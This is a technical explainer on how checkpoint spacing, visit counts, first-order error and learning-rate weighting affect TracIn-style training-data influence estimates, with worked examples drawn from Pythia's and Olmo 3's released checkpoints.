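# Checkpoint spacing and approximation error in TracIn-style influence estimates

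## What TracIn computes and what a released training run contains

TracIn estimates how much a single training example changed a machine-learning model's loss on a test example (the loss is higher when the model predicts worse). *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a way to find mislabelled data and explain individual predictions. The idea is to credit each training example with the change in test loss at every step that used it. This requires the model's parameters at every step, which almost nobody keeps for a large model, so in practice people use a few saved copies, called checkpoints. Saving checkpoints closer together removes some of the resulting difference from the step-by-step figure, but the rest remains however many checkpoints there are.

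A neural network's adjustable numbers, called its parameters, form a vector $w$. For an example $z$ with loss $\ell(w,z)$, the gradient $\nabla\ell(w,z)$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. At each training step, the training program computes the gradient on a group of examples, called a minibatch, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, or step size, $\eta_t$ scales this move. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at a particular step.

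### Idealized influence and the dense sum

Suppose that each step uses one training example, and that step $t$ takes the parameters from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$. The idealized influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$ is the total drop in loss on $z'$ over the steps that used $z$:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\left[\ell(w_t,z')-\ell(w_{t+1},z')\right]$$

Examples with positive scores are "proponents" of the test example; those with negative scores are "opponents".

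In a three-step run, the test loss might go from 3.0 to 2.6, up to 2.7, then down to 2.1. If example A supplied the first and third steps and example B the second, A has an influence of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and B has −0.1. These sum to 0.9, the total drop from 3.0 to 2.1. The influences sum to the total drop for any model, because each step uses exactly one example and the intermediate losses cancel. Pruthi and colleagues prove this additivity property as a lemma and compare it to the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the difference between a function's values at two points from its gradients along a path between them.

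Influence in this sense therefore describes one particular training run, not what the loss would have been without the example. If a training set contains two copies of the same picture, deleting one may barely change the final loss, even though the two copies together lowered it during training. Pruthi and colleagues consider this difference an advantage of TracIn.

The idealized version has two practical problems. It requires either knowing the test example during training or saving every set of parameters. Real training also uses minibatches, so each update is computed from many examples, and there is no obvious way to divide the change in loss among them.

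A first-order approximation deals with the minibatches. If the step is small, the loss is close to linear over it:

$$\ell(w_{t+1},z')\approx\ell(w_t,z')+\nabla\ell(w_t,z')\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

In plain stochastic gradient descent, the parameter change $w_{t+1}-w_t$ equals $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(w_t,z_t)$. The loss on $z'$ therefore drops by about $\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z_t)$, with an error of order $\eta_t^2$. This dot product, called a gradient product, is positive when a small gradient step on one example would also lower the loss on the other.

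With a minibatch $B_t$ of $b$ examples, the update uses the average of $b$ gradients. A dot product with an average is the average of the dot products, so each member gets its own share. With $g_t(z)$ as shorthand for the gradient $\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$, the sum becomes:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\;g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$$

This is TracIn proper, also called the dense sum because it has a term for every step at which the run used $z$. Summed over all training examples, it again gives the total drop in loss, but now only up to the first-order error. Anyone with the parameters before and after a step can test the approximation at that step by comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted one. The formula is specific to plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer used for Pythia and most other language models, updates the parameters differently and needs a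 different sum.

### The checkpoint sum

The dense sum still requires $w_t$ at every relevant step. TracInCP, the version people actually run, makes do with $k$ checkpoints saved at steps $t_1,\dots,t_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\;g_{t_i}(z)\cdot g_{t_i}(z')$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the step size between checkpoint $i-1$ and checkpoint $i$, and $g_{t_i}(z)$ is the gradient on $z$ at checkpoint $i$. Two assumptions lead from the dense sum to this one. The run visits each training example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, and the step size stays constant over that stretch. Each example then has one use per interval, and the formula replaces the gradients at the moment of use with the gradients at the next checkpoint. (The factor $1/b$ has gone, which makes no difference to a ranking if the batch size is fixed.)

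The dense sum runs over the steps that used $z$, while the checkpoint sum runs over all $k$ checkpoints for every example, so the checkpoint sum does not depend on when the run used $z$, or on whether it did. In a footnote, Pruthi and colleagues call this an improvement in a sense, since a second run would visit the examples in a different order anyway. They also offer a counterfactual reading, in which TracInCP approximates the influence an example would have had if the run had visited it at each of the checkpoints. On that reading, one can legitimately score a text that was never in the training data, as long as one remembers that the text played no part in producing the checkpoints.

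When a model makes many passes over a small dataset, the two readings are nearly the same. Pruthi and colleagues worked mostly in that setting, but they did not keep to one visit per interval. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, for 270 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data) and used the checkpoint from every 30th epoch, so the run visited each image 30 times for every term in the sum. This miscounts every image by the same factor, so the miscount alone does not change the ranking. They also say that only the additivity property depends on the one-visit assumption, and that TracInCP is a useful measure without it.

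Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so the influence an example had through its actual training history differs from the influence it would have had if it were visited at each checkpoint.

### Pythia's checkpoint grid

The standard case for studying this in language models is Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built to study how models change during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed.

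Every run lasted 143,000 steps. EleutherAI saved the parameters at step 0, before any training, then at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, then at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. That makes one initial checkpoint, ten early ones and 143 on the regular grid: 154 in all. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The rest is arithmetic:

| Quantity | Value |
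|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 2,097,152 |
| Tokens per 1,000-step interval | 2,097,152,000 |
| Sequences per 1,000-step interval | 1,024,000 |
| Sequences in the whole run | 146,432,000 |
| Parameter states from step 0 to step 143,000 | 143,001 |
| Share of those states saved | about 0.11% |

So one checkpoint stands in for about a million sequences. The early checkpoints barely change this, since 142,000 of the 143,000 steps fall in intervals of the full 1,000. In those intervals, the run uses a sequence, on average, about 500 steps away from the checkpoint whose gradients TracInCP would assign to it.

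Saving all 143,001 states of the 12-billion-parameter model would have been expensive, since they would take up about 3.4 petabytes at two bytes per parameter. The states of the 70-million-parameter model would take up about 20 terabytes, which a laboratory could store with some effort.

The number of terms in the dense sum also depends on the number of passes over the data. According to EleutherAI's model card, *Pythia-70M*, the standard models saw just under one epoch of the Pile and the deduplicated models about one and a half. Duplicates aside, a sequence in a standard run is used at one step, in one checkpoint interval, so its dense sum has one term, while its checkpoint sum has 153, one for each checkpoint saved after training began.

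A researcher can also use only some of the saved checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues recommend sampling where the loss is falling steadily, more often where it falls faster, and avoiding the start of training, where the loss fluctuates. Pythia's checkpoints are closest together at the very start, so a researcher who follows this advice will probably discard some of the ten early ones.

### What else the release contains

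TracInCP needs only the parameters at the checkpoints, the step sizes and the text of the examples. Any closer approximation to the dense sum also needs the order in which the run read its data, a record of the learning rate, and the state of the optimizer. Releases vary widely in how much of this they include, and Pythia includes more than most.

Biderman and colleagues published Pythia's tokenized training data with a script that rebuilds the training batches in their original order. The project's README also describes a tool that writes out the contents of the batches between two chosen steps, so researchers can look up when a Pythia model was trained on a given passage. For the smaller sizes, EleutherAI also trained nine extra runs with different random seeds, and its *PolyPythias* collection includes training-data information for each seed.

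A run's checkpoint labels and published data order can be wrong. The superseded "v0" Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches twice as large as the other sizes did. EleutherAI relabelled their checkpoints to match the other sizes, so "step1000" in those runs was really step 500. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, one individual's account of trying to retrain the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model, concludes that EleutherAI most likely trained that model on the standard Pile by mistake. This is a single unconfirmed investigation, but if it is right, the published data order for that model is wrong, and any influence score that relies on it credits batches the model was not trained on.

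**Learning rate.** The Pythia README links to the training configuration files, so a user can calculate the step size at any step without a log. The peak rate ranges from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 for the two largest, and in the current release every run decays to a tenth of its peak. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which analyses the differences between successive Pythia checkpoints, reports that the learning rate on the cosine schedule changes by no more than a few percent within any 1,000-step window. The assumption of a constant step size is therefore close to true for most of the run, but not during the initial warmup.

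EleutherAI has also released training-loss logs, but not for every model. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) found public logs for the models it examined from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but none for the later 14- and 31-million-parameter models. The logs for two sizes are split into pieces that the user has to join. The same study treats the Pythia-1B checkpoint at step 116,000 as defective and masks the windows around it. This checkpoint is worth inspecting before computing a checkpoint sum for Pythia-1B, because a bad checkpoint distorts the score of every example.

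Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. These Adam moments are needed to reconstruct exactly how the optimizer scaled an update. According to the Pythia README, optimizer states can be downloaded only for the final step because the files are large, and other steps must be requested. However, an undated EleutherAI card, *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, lists Adam moments and the training configuration at all 154 steps. For that model size, at least, a researcher should be able to apply Adam's own scaling at each checkpoint. EleutherAI has also published optimizer states for its later *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, which tests whether filtering pretraining data keeps dangerous knowledge out of models.

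The Pythia release lacks the parameters between checkpoints. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that calculating each example's exact contribution requires the parameters at every training step, while public releases typically have only sparse checkpoints. The way to recover the missing parameters is to replay training from a checkpoint with the recorded batches, saving as often as needed. Pythia-1B seems to have what this requires, but it is less certain that a replay would reproduce the original run. In the 2.8-billion-parameter experiments, the number of gradient-accumulation steps (how many smaller pieces the program splits a batch into before updating the parameters) had the largest effect on the quality of the reproduction. The type of GPU and the software versions had smaller effects.

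Training a new run with more frequent checkpoints is easier. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) released *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, a retrained Pythia-160M with checkpoints every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 up to step 10,000. It has about 100 checkpoints over a range where the original has 21. Its loss on held-out text differs from the deduplicated original's by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. Such runs are good for studying how checkpoint spacing affects a score, but they cannot replace the original run's missing checkpoints, because runs with similar losses can have different parameters.

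### A more recent run: Olmo 3

Newer open releases cover much longer training runs, but their checkpoints are no closer together. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its Olmo 3 base models on 5.93 trillion tokens at 7 billion parameters and 5.50 trillion at 32 billion, according to the model card for the larger one, *Olmo-3-1125-32B*. Ai2 has released intermediate checkpoints, along with the code and the data mixes. The card doesn't give the checkpoint spacing, but the list used in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) suggests a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. It includes steps 1,411,000, 1,412,000 and 1,413,000 of the first training stage, which ended at step 1,413,814.

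Dividing 5.93 trillion tokens by that last step number gives about 4.19 million tokens per step, twice Pythia's batch size, so the list apparently refers to the 7-billion-parameter model. If the grid is complete, the release includes about one in a thousand training states, the same share as Pythia, with twice as many tokens between checkpoints.

Checkpoint merging makes the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 harder to trace. Ai2 trained two versions of the model's middle stage, merged them, continued training on long documents, and then merged the last four checkpoints into the final model. A merge changes the parameters without using any training example, so the resulting change in test loss can't be attributed to any example, and the influences no longer add up to the total drop in loss. Ai2 did no merging for the 7-billion-parameter model, which makes it the better candidate for tracing.

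## How sparse checkpoints create error

The dense sum and the checkpoint sum both approximate an integral. Suppose the learning rate shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match. The parameters then follow a smooth path, and the running total of the step sizes, $\tau$, works as a clock along it. At each moment the loss on a test example $z'$ falls at a rate that depends on the gradient products between $z'$ and the training examples in the current minibatch. The influence of one example $z$ is its share of that fall, added up over the run:

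$$\text{Influence}(z,z')=\int \frac{I_z(\tau)}{b}\;g_\tau(z)\cdot g_\tau(z')\;d\tau$$

Here $I_z(\tau)$ is 1 while the run is using $z$ and 0 the rest of the time, and $b$ is the batch size.

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) proved the corresponding result for a model's outputs. As the step size approaches zero, a trained model's output equals its output before training plus one term for each training example. Each term comes from a "path kernel", the integral of the dot product of two output gradients along the path the parameters take during training. Weighting that dot product by the derivative of the loss on each example turns it into the gradient product above. The proof covers training on the full dataset at every step, and Domingos extends it to minibatches with the factor $I_z$. He leaves open how well the result describes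 models trained with larger steps.

The dense sum estimates this integral with one rectangle per step, whose width is the step size and whose height is the gradient product at the start of the step. The checkpoint sum uses one wide rectangle per checkpoint interval. Its height is wrong whenever the gradient product at the checkpoint differs from the gradient product at the step that used the example, and the resulting error is called spacing error. The checkpoint sum also drops the factor $I_z$, which causes a separate problem in single-pass training.

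### A bound for one interval

Let $G_t=g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$ be the gradient product at step $t$. If the run used $z$ at step $s$, and a researcher scores it with the gradients from checkpoint $c$, the spacing error is:

$$E=\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,(G_c-G_s)$$

Both gradients can change between $s$ and $c$. Adding and subtracting $g_s(z)\cdot g_c(z')$ separates the two changes:

$$G_c-G_s=\big[g_c(z)-g_s(z)\big]\cdot g_c(z')+g_s(z)\cdot\big[g_c(z')-g_s(z')\big]$$

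Suppose that no gradient in this stretch of training is longer than $M$, and that moving the parameters a distance $d$ changes a gradient by at most $Ld$. (The constant $L$ is large where the loss surface curves sharply.) Each term on the right is then at most $LM$ times the distance between the two sets of parameters, so:

$$|E|\le\frac{2LM\,\eta_s}{b}\,\|w_c-w_s\|$$

In plain gradient descent, step $r$ moves the parameters by $\eta_r$ times the length of the minibatch gradient, which is at most $\eta_r M$. The total distance can't exceed the sum of these moves:

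$$|E|\le\frac{2LM^2\,\eta_s}{b}\sum_{r\text{ between }s\text{ and }c}\eta_r$$

With a constant step size, this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps between the training example's use and the checkpoint, so halving the checkpoint interval halves the worst-case error. Halving the learning rate cuts the bound to a quarter and the score to half, so the worst-case relative error also halves.

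The bound is loose because successive steps partly cancel, leaving the parameters closer to where they started than the sum of the step lengths implies. The measured distance between two neighbouring checkpoints can't safely replace that sum, because the parameters may have moved further away during the interval and come back.

### The checkpoint before and the checkpoint after

TracInCP takes its gradients from the first checkpoint after the example's use. If the gradient product falls throughout the interval, that checkpoint gives a value that is too low, and the previous checkpoint gives one that is too high. If it rises throughout, the errors are reversed. In either case the true value lies between the two, which is the argument for averaging them.

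A model with a single parameter shows how well this works. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 aw^2$, where $a$ is the curvature, and let the training example and the test example be identical. Gradient descent starts at $w_0$ with a step size such that $\eta a=0.01$, so each step multiplies $w$ by 0.99. The gradient is $aw$ and the gradient product is $a^2w^2$, which shrinks by a factor of $0.99^2=0.9801$ per step. Run to convergence, the loss falls from $\tfrac12 aw_0^2$ to zero. In units of $aw_0^2$, the true drop is 0.500, and the dense sum is:

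$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.01\times0.9801^{\,t}=\frac{0.01}{0.0199}=0.5025$$

Every step uses the example, so each term in the checkpoint sums must count once for every step in its interval. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, the earlier-checkpoint sum is $0.1/(1-0.9801^{10})=0.549$.

| Checkpoint spacing | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.5025 | 0.4925 | 0.4975 |
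| Every 10 steps | 0.549 | 0.449 | 0.499 |
| Every 100 steps | 1.155 | 0.155 | 0.655 |

At a spacing of 10 steps, the one-sided sums are 9% above and 11% below the dense sum, and their average is less than 1% off. At 100 steps, the earlier-checkpoint sum is more than twice the dense sum, the later-checkpoint sum is less than a third of it, and their average is 30% too high.

Averaging works when the gradient product changes roughly linearly between the checkpoints. Over 10 steps, it falls by 18%, almost linearly. Over 100 steps, it falls by 87%, mostly early in the interval, so the curve lies far below the straight line joining its endpoints.

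The bound behaves similarly. For this model, it allows the gradient product to change by 2% of its starting value per step. Over the first 10 steps, it allows a change of 20%, close to the actual 18%. Over 100 steps, it allows 200%, which is no constraint because the product can only shrink towards zero.

The error here depends on the product of the spacing, the step size and the curvature. A real network has many directions with very different curvatures, so the same spacing can be fine for some and far too wide for others. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as in Pythia, a direction with $\eta a=0.00001$ would give one-sided sums of 0.505 and 0.495, while a direction with $\eta a=0.01$ would give 10.0 and nearly zero.

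When the run used an example only once in the interval, a plain average of the two checkpoints is a good choice only if the step is unknown. If the data order is available, a researcher can weight the two checkpoints by how close they are to the step where the example was used. For a sequence used at step 10,100, the gradient product at step 10,000 would get a weight of 0.9 and the one at step 11,000 a weight of 0.1. This requires one more training gradient per sequence, but no more checkpoints.

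### Error inside a single step

Even with every step saved, the dense sum in the example is 0.5025 instead of 0.500 because of error in the first-order approximation. The loss gets less steep as $w$ moves towards zero, so the gradient at the start of a step overstates how much the loss will fall.

Averaging the test gradient at the start and end of each step, while keeping the training gradient at its starting value, corrects the error and gives exactly 0.500. Averaging the product of the two gradients instead overcorrects, to 0.4975, because the training gradient doesn't change during a step. The training program computes it once and then moves the parameters in a straight line, along which only the test gradient changes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) generalizes the correct method with an "exact path kernel" that integrates the test gradient along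 each step while holding the training gradient fixed.

An error of half a percent is harmless, but first-order error can be far larger. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured it on small image classifiers. Its method, Loss Change Allocation, divides the change in training loss among a network's parameters instead of its training examples, but integrates the loss gradient along the same path. Using only the gradient at the start of each step overstated the total drop in loss by between 75% and about 4,250% in all nine combinations of network and optimizer. Combining the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 (Simpson's rule), and subdividing steps where necessary, reduced the error in the total to below 0.3%.

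The 4,250% figure comes from a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by plain gradient descent without momentum. For that optimizer, the first-order total equals the sum of every example's dense TracIn influence on the training loss, so those influences would add up to more than 40 times the actual drop in that loss.

The one-parameter model suggests how this can happen. Its dense sum is $1/(1-\eta a/2)$ times the true drop in loss, which is 40 times when $\eta a=1.95$. At that step size, each update overshoots the minimum and lands at almost the same loss on the other side. The gradient at the start of the step implies a large drop, but the loss hardly changes. Consistent with this, Lan and colleagues found that the average weight in the MNIST network reversed direction every 3.5 steps, more often than in any of their other configurations.

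First-order error can also distort a ranking, since the overstatement is greatest in the sharpest directions and favours examples whose gradients point along them. Pruthi and colleagues found that predicted and actual loss changes on MNIST correlated closely, but this may not reveal how large the bias is, because the correlation would be the same if every prediction were too high by the same factor.

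Checkpoints allow a check on the total change in loss over an interval because, as Lan and colleagues note, every path between two sets of parameters gives the same total. A researcher can evaluate the test loss at both checkpoints and compare the actual drop with the drop predicted by summing the gradient products for all the examples in between. A large mismatch makes the individual scores suspect. Even when the totals match, the division among examples may still be wrong, because it depends on the path the run actually took.

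### How quickly gradient products change in real networks

The bound's usefulness depends on its constants, $L$ and $M$, which nobody can read directly from a released model. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured a closely related quantity, the speed at which the kernel changes during training, for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel is a matrix of the dot products of the output gradients for every pair of examples in a set. They defined the distance between two kernels as one minus their cosine similarity, and the kernel velocity as the distance covered per unit of training time, measured over gaps of 0.4 epochs.

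The kernel changed quickly for the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow, roughly constant speed. Fort and colleagues saw the same pattern in a run with a constant learning rate, so learning rate decay can't fully explain the slowdown.

This suggests that a given spacing causes the most error early in training. But the spacing error can be large even when the kernel changes slowly. For a model with one output, the gradient product is the kernel entry multiplied by the derivative of the loss on each of the two examples. In the one-parameter model, with $w$ as the output, the kernel is constant, so the spacing error comes entirely from the loss derivatives, which shrink as the model fits the example. Kernel distance also ignores changes in the kernel's overall size, which do affect the checkpoint sum.

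It is also unclear how far the timing carries over to language models. Two or three epochs of CIFAR have no obvious equivalent in a run that uses most of its text only once, and a language model may change abruptly well after the start. For *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the training origins of particular attention heads, researchers retrained the four smallest Pythia sizes because they judged the usual spacing of public checkpoints too coarse to capture the heads' rapid formation. They saved checkpoints far more often while the heads were forming. The bound also supports concentrating checkpoints where the gradients change fastest, since the error in an interval depends on how far the parameters move rather than on the number of steps as such.

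Higher-order integration is another possibility. In the one-parameter model, applying Simpson's rule across checkpoints 100 steps apart gives 0.527, much better than the 0.655 from averaging. However, this relies on the gradient product varying smoothly between checkpoints, and real training is not smooth. In a CIFAR-10 network trained by gradient descent with momentum, Lan and colleagues found that the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps and its gradient changed sign every 9.5 steps, so a checkpoint records each weight at an arbitrary point in its oscillation.

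If Pythia's weights move in a similar way, using checkpoints every 500 steps instead of every 1,000 would reduce the error from slow drift but leave the error from these oscillations about the same. Capturing the oscillations would require checkpoints every few steps. Some of the error they cause should cancel across millions of parameters, and more should cancel across many checkpoints, but how much cancels would have to be measured.

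### The visit-count problem

The discussion so far concerns only the height of the rectangles. The checkpoint sum also omits the factor $I_z$, which determines which rectangles should be included.

Ignoring when a run used a sequence does little harm over many epochs, but in single-pass pretraining $I_z$ is nonzero at only one step. Of the 153 checkpoints in a Pythia checkpoint sum, at most two are next to that step. The terms from the others estimate the effect that training on the sequence would have had at other points in the run.

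*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) calls such a term a "hypothetical loss reduction". In its fine-tuning experiments, computing hypothetical reductions at every training step instead of at ten checkpoints made little difference to the predictions, but using actual loss reductions improved them considerably.

Dropping $I_z$ can distort the relative sizes of scores because gradient products change during training. If they stayed constant, every score would be too large by the same factor, which would be harmless. Suppose a passage appears twice in the training data, at step 2,000 and at step 140,000, and its gradient product with a test example falls from 1 to 0.01 in between. Ignoring the step sizes, the first copy's dense score is 100 times the second's, but the checkpoint sum gives both copies the same score.

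Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to know. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) count it as an advantage in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. They point out that dense scores for identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude purely because of the order of the data, and that the checkpoint sum is closer to the average influence over random orders. They also report that the checkpoint sum routinely outperforms the dense sum on practical tasks.

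EleutherAI reports about one and a half epochs of training for the deduplicated Pythia models, so these runs used roughly half of their text twice and the rest once. One pass takes about 95,000 of the 143,000 steps, or about 200 billion tokens. A dense score has one term for text used once and two for text used twice, while the checkpoint sum has 153 terms for both. The miscount is therefore no longer the same for every example, and ignoring it understates the influence of text used twice relative to text used once.

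### Scoring an example beside its own step

A researcher who knows the data order can restore $I_z$ by looking up the step $s$ at which the run used a sequence and scoring it only at a neighbouring checkpoint $c(s)$:

$$\text{OwnInterval}(z,z')=\frac{\eta_s}{b}\;g_{c(s)}(z)\cdot g_{c(s)}(z')$$

A sequence that the run used twice gets two terms in the score. The score estimates how much the run's actual uses of $z$ lowered the loss on $z'$. It still contains spacing error, but the error shrinks as checkpoints get closer together, and the score equals the dense sum when every step is saved.

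The sum over all checkpoints estimates how much a text like $z$ would have lowered the loss if it had turned up at a random point in training. Holding the path of the parameters fixed, the average over all $T$ possible positions is:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,G_t\;\approx\;\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{k}n_i\,\frac{\eta_i}{b}\,G_{t_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of steps in interval $i$. Adding checkpoints brings the sum closer to this average. It never brings it closer to the dense score of a sequence that the run used once.

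The standard TracInCP formula omits $n_i$, the number of training steps that checkpoint $i$ represents. This doesn't affect rankings when checkpoints are evenly spaced, but Pythia's are not. Its ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512 supply 6.5% of the 153 terms but cover only 0.4% of the steps. The low step sizes at the start of training reduce the weight of these checkpoints, but weighting all checkpoints equally removes that reduction. It is safer to include $n_i$ or leave the early checkpoints out.

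The own-interval score is the right one for tracing where a particular model picked up a fact or a behaviour. The average over checkpoints makes more sense for choosing data for a future run, because the data order will be different. The average is also the only option for a text that wasn't in the training data or for a run whose data order is unavailable.

The own-interval score needs only one training gradient, instead of 153, for each use of a sequence, and it still needs the test gradient at every checkpoint. But it depends on a single noisy gradient product, while the all-checkpoint score averages over many. If the score uses the later neighbouring checkpoint, the model has already trained on $z$, and the training gradient will be too small if the model has memorized the text. The earlier checkpoint avoids this problem, but its model has seen less of the other data.

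### Which errors denser checkpoints reduce

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, sort the errors of methods like TracIn into three groups. Config-level error comes from a formula that doesn't match the actual training procedure, for example one written for a different optimizer or learning-rate schedule. Algorithm-level error comes from approximations such as linearizing the loss or the path of the parameters. System-level error comes from floating-point rounding and nondeterministic hardware, and it affects even direct retraining. Error from checkpoint spacing would count as algorithm-level, but the methods they analyse follow every training step and so don't have it.

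Deng and colleagues measure all of these errors against trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO), the change in the final test loss after removing one example from one step and repeating the rest of the run unchanged. The dense sum instead adds up the loss changes at the steps where an example is used, without accounting for how later training alters their effect. In the one-parameter model, skipping one step changes nothing at convergence, because the remaining steps still bring $w$ to zero, yet the dense sum gives that step a positive score. The difference seems to matter in practice. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found that gradient products at one checkpoint barely predicted the results of retraining, while a method that followed the next 100 steps predicted them well.

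| Source of error | Do denser checkpoints reduce it? |
|---|---|
| First-order error within a step | No. The dense sum has it too. A smaller learning rate reduces it, as does evaluating the test gradient at several points within the step. |
| Spacing error | Yes, roughly in proportion to the spacing when the gradient product changes smoothly. Oscillations may persist until the spacing is only a few steps. |
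| Visit count | No. In a sum over all checkpoints, extra checkpoints add more hypothetical uses. The data order fixes it. |
| Step-size weights | Partly. The step size varies less over a shorter interval, but the recorded schedule gives the correct weights at any spacing. |
| Optimizer mismatch | No. A formula for plain gradient descent is wrong for Adam at every step. |
| Neglect of later training | No. The score needs an extra term for how later updates change the example's effect. |

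## Learning-rate warmup and decay

The learning rate multiplies each gradient product in a TracIn sum, so the same product counts ten times as much at a rate of 0.001 as at 0.0001. It also affects how far each update moves the parameters, and so how quickly the gradients at a checkpoint go out of date. Most training runs begin with warmup, in which the rate rises from near zero to its peak, and continue with decay, in which it falls again.

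### The right weight for an interval

The average over all possible positions of a text gives interval $i$ the weight $n_i\eta_i$, the number of steps times a single step size. When the rate changes within the interval, the schedule still gives every step size, so a researcher can simply add them up:

$$\frac{1}{bT}\sum_{i=1}^{k}S_i\,G_{t_i},\qquad S_i=\sum_{t\text{ in interval }i}\eta_t$$

The right weight for an interval is therefore $S_i$, the total of its step sizes.

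One common shortcut is to weight each checkpoint by its learning rate, which ignores the interval's length. Another is to weight every checkpoint equally, which ignores both the interval's length and the learning rate. Pruthi and colleagues found that equal weights gave similar results on CIFAR-10, but their earliest checkpoint came after warmup had finished.

The own-interval score uses the learning rate at the actual step, so it doesn't need $S_i$, and it gives less weight to texts used after the rate has decayed. If a deduplicated Pythia run used a passage at step 5,000 and again at step 100,000, the rate at the second use was about 29% of the peak. With equal gradient products, the first use would count 3.4 times as much as the second. A list of top-scoring texts will therefore favor those used near the peak. Looking at the gradient products on their own can help show whether those texts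 were also unusually relevant.

### Pythia's schedule

EleutherAI's configuration file for the deduplicated 1-billion-parameter model sets a warmup of 1% of the 143,000 steps, which is 1,430 steps, then a cosine decay with a minimum of one tenth of the peak. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* gives the same schedule for six sizes from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and adds that the rate has no constant stretch at the end. As a fraction of the peak, the rate at step $t$ is:

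$$\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\max}}=\begin{cases}t/1430 & t\le 1430\\[4pt] 0.55+0.45\cos\!\left(\pi\,\dfrac{t-1430}{141570}\right) & t>1430\end{cases}$$

Warmup contributes the equivalent of 715 steps at the peak rate and decay contributes 77,864, for a total of about 78,579. The first 1,000 steps contribute 350, or about 0.45% of the total.

The configuration file gives the minimum learning rate but not how the training program applies it. If the rate followed a cosine towards zero and the program stopped the decay at a tenth of the peak, the rate would be constant from about step 115,000, and the first 1,000 steps would contribute 0.47%. The lack of a constant stretch suggests that the program doesn't do this, and the early weights would be nearly the same either way.

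The peak rate is less certain for the 1-billion-parameter model. Biderman and colleagues list 0.0003, while the configuration file has 0.00025. The discrepancy doesn't affect a ranking, since a wrong peak multiplies every weight by the same factor. The old "v0" versions of the two largest models need a separate calculation because their rate decayed to zero, so using the rate at the checkpoint would give their final checkpoint no weight.

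The table compares the three ways of weighting Pythia's 153 checkpoints after step 0. It follows the TracInCP convention, in which each checkpoint represents the steps leading up to it.

| Checkpoints | Summed step sizes | Rate at the checkpoint | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 512 (10 checkpoints) | 0.12% | 0.90% | 6.5% |
| Step 1,000 (1) | 0.33% | 0.88% | 0.65% |
| Steps 2,000 to 11,000 (10) | 12.6% | 12.6% | 6.5% |
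| Steps 12,000 to 133,000 (122) | 85.6% | 84.3% | 79.7% |
| Steps 134,000 to 143,000 (10) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.5% |

Weighting all checkpoints equally gives the ten earliest 56 times their proper share. Weighting each checkpoint by its learning rate reduces this to about eight times. The remaining error comes from treating an interval of one or two steps like an interval of a thousand.

The overcount is smaller if each checkpoint represents the steps that follow it. The 11 checkpoints from step 0 to step 512 then cover the first 1,000 steps. They make up 7% of all checkpoints, but the steps they cover account for 0.45% of the summed learning rate, so weighting all checkpoints equally overcounts them about sixteenfold.

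Equal weights also give the end of the run too much weight. They count the last ten checkpoints as much as the ten from step 2,000 to step 11,000, although the earlier group has about 9.5 times the summed step size. Discarding the early checkpoints does not correct this. Computing $S_i$ fixes both problems and takes a few lines of code, so there is little reason to use either shortcut when the schedule is public.

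### Changes in the rate within an interval

After warmup, the learning rate on the schedule above changes by at most 3.2% over 1,000 steps, with the fastest relative change near step 115,000. Treating the rate as constant within an interval is therefore unlikely to add much error compared with the spacing error.

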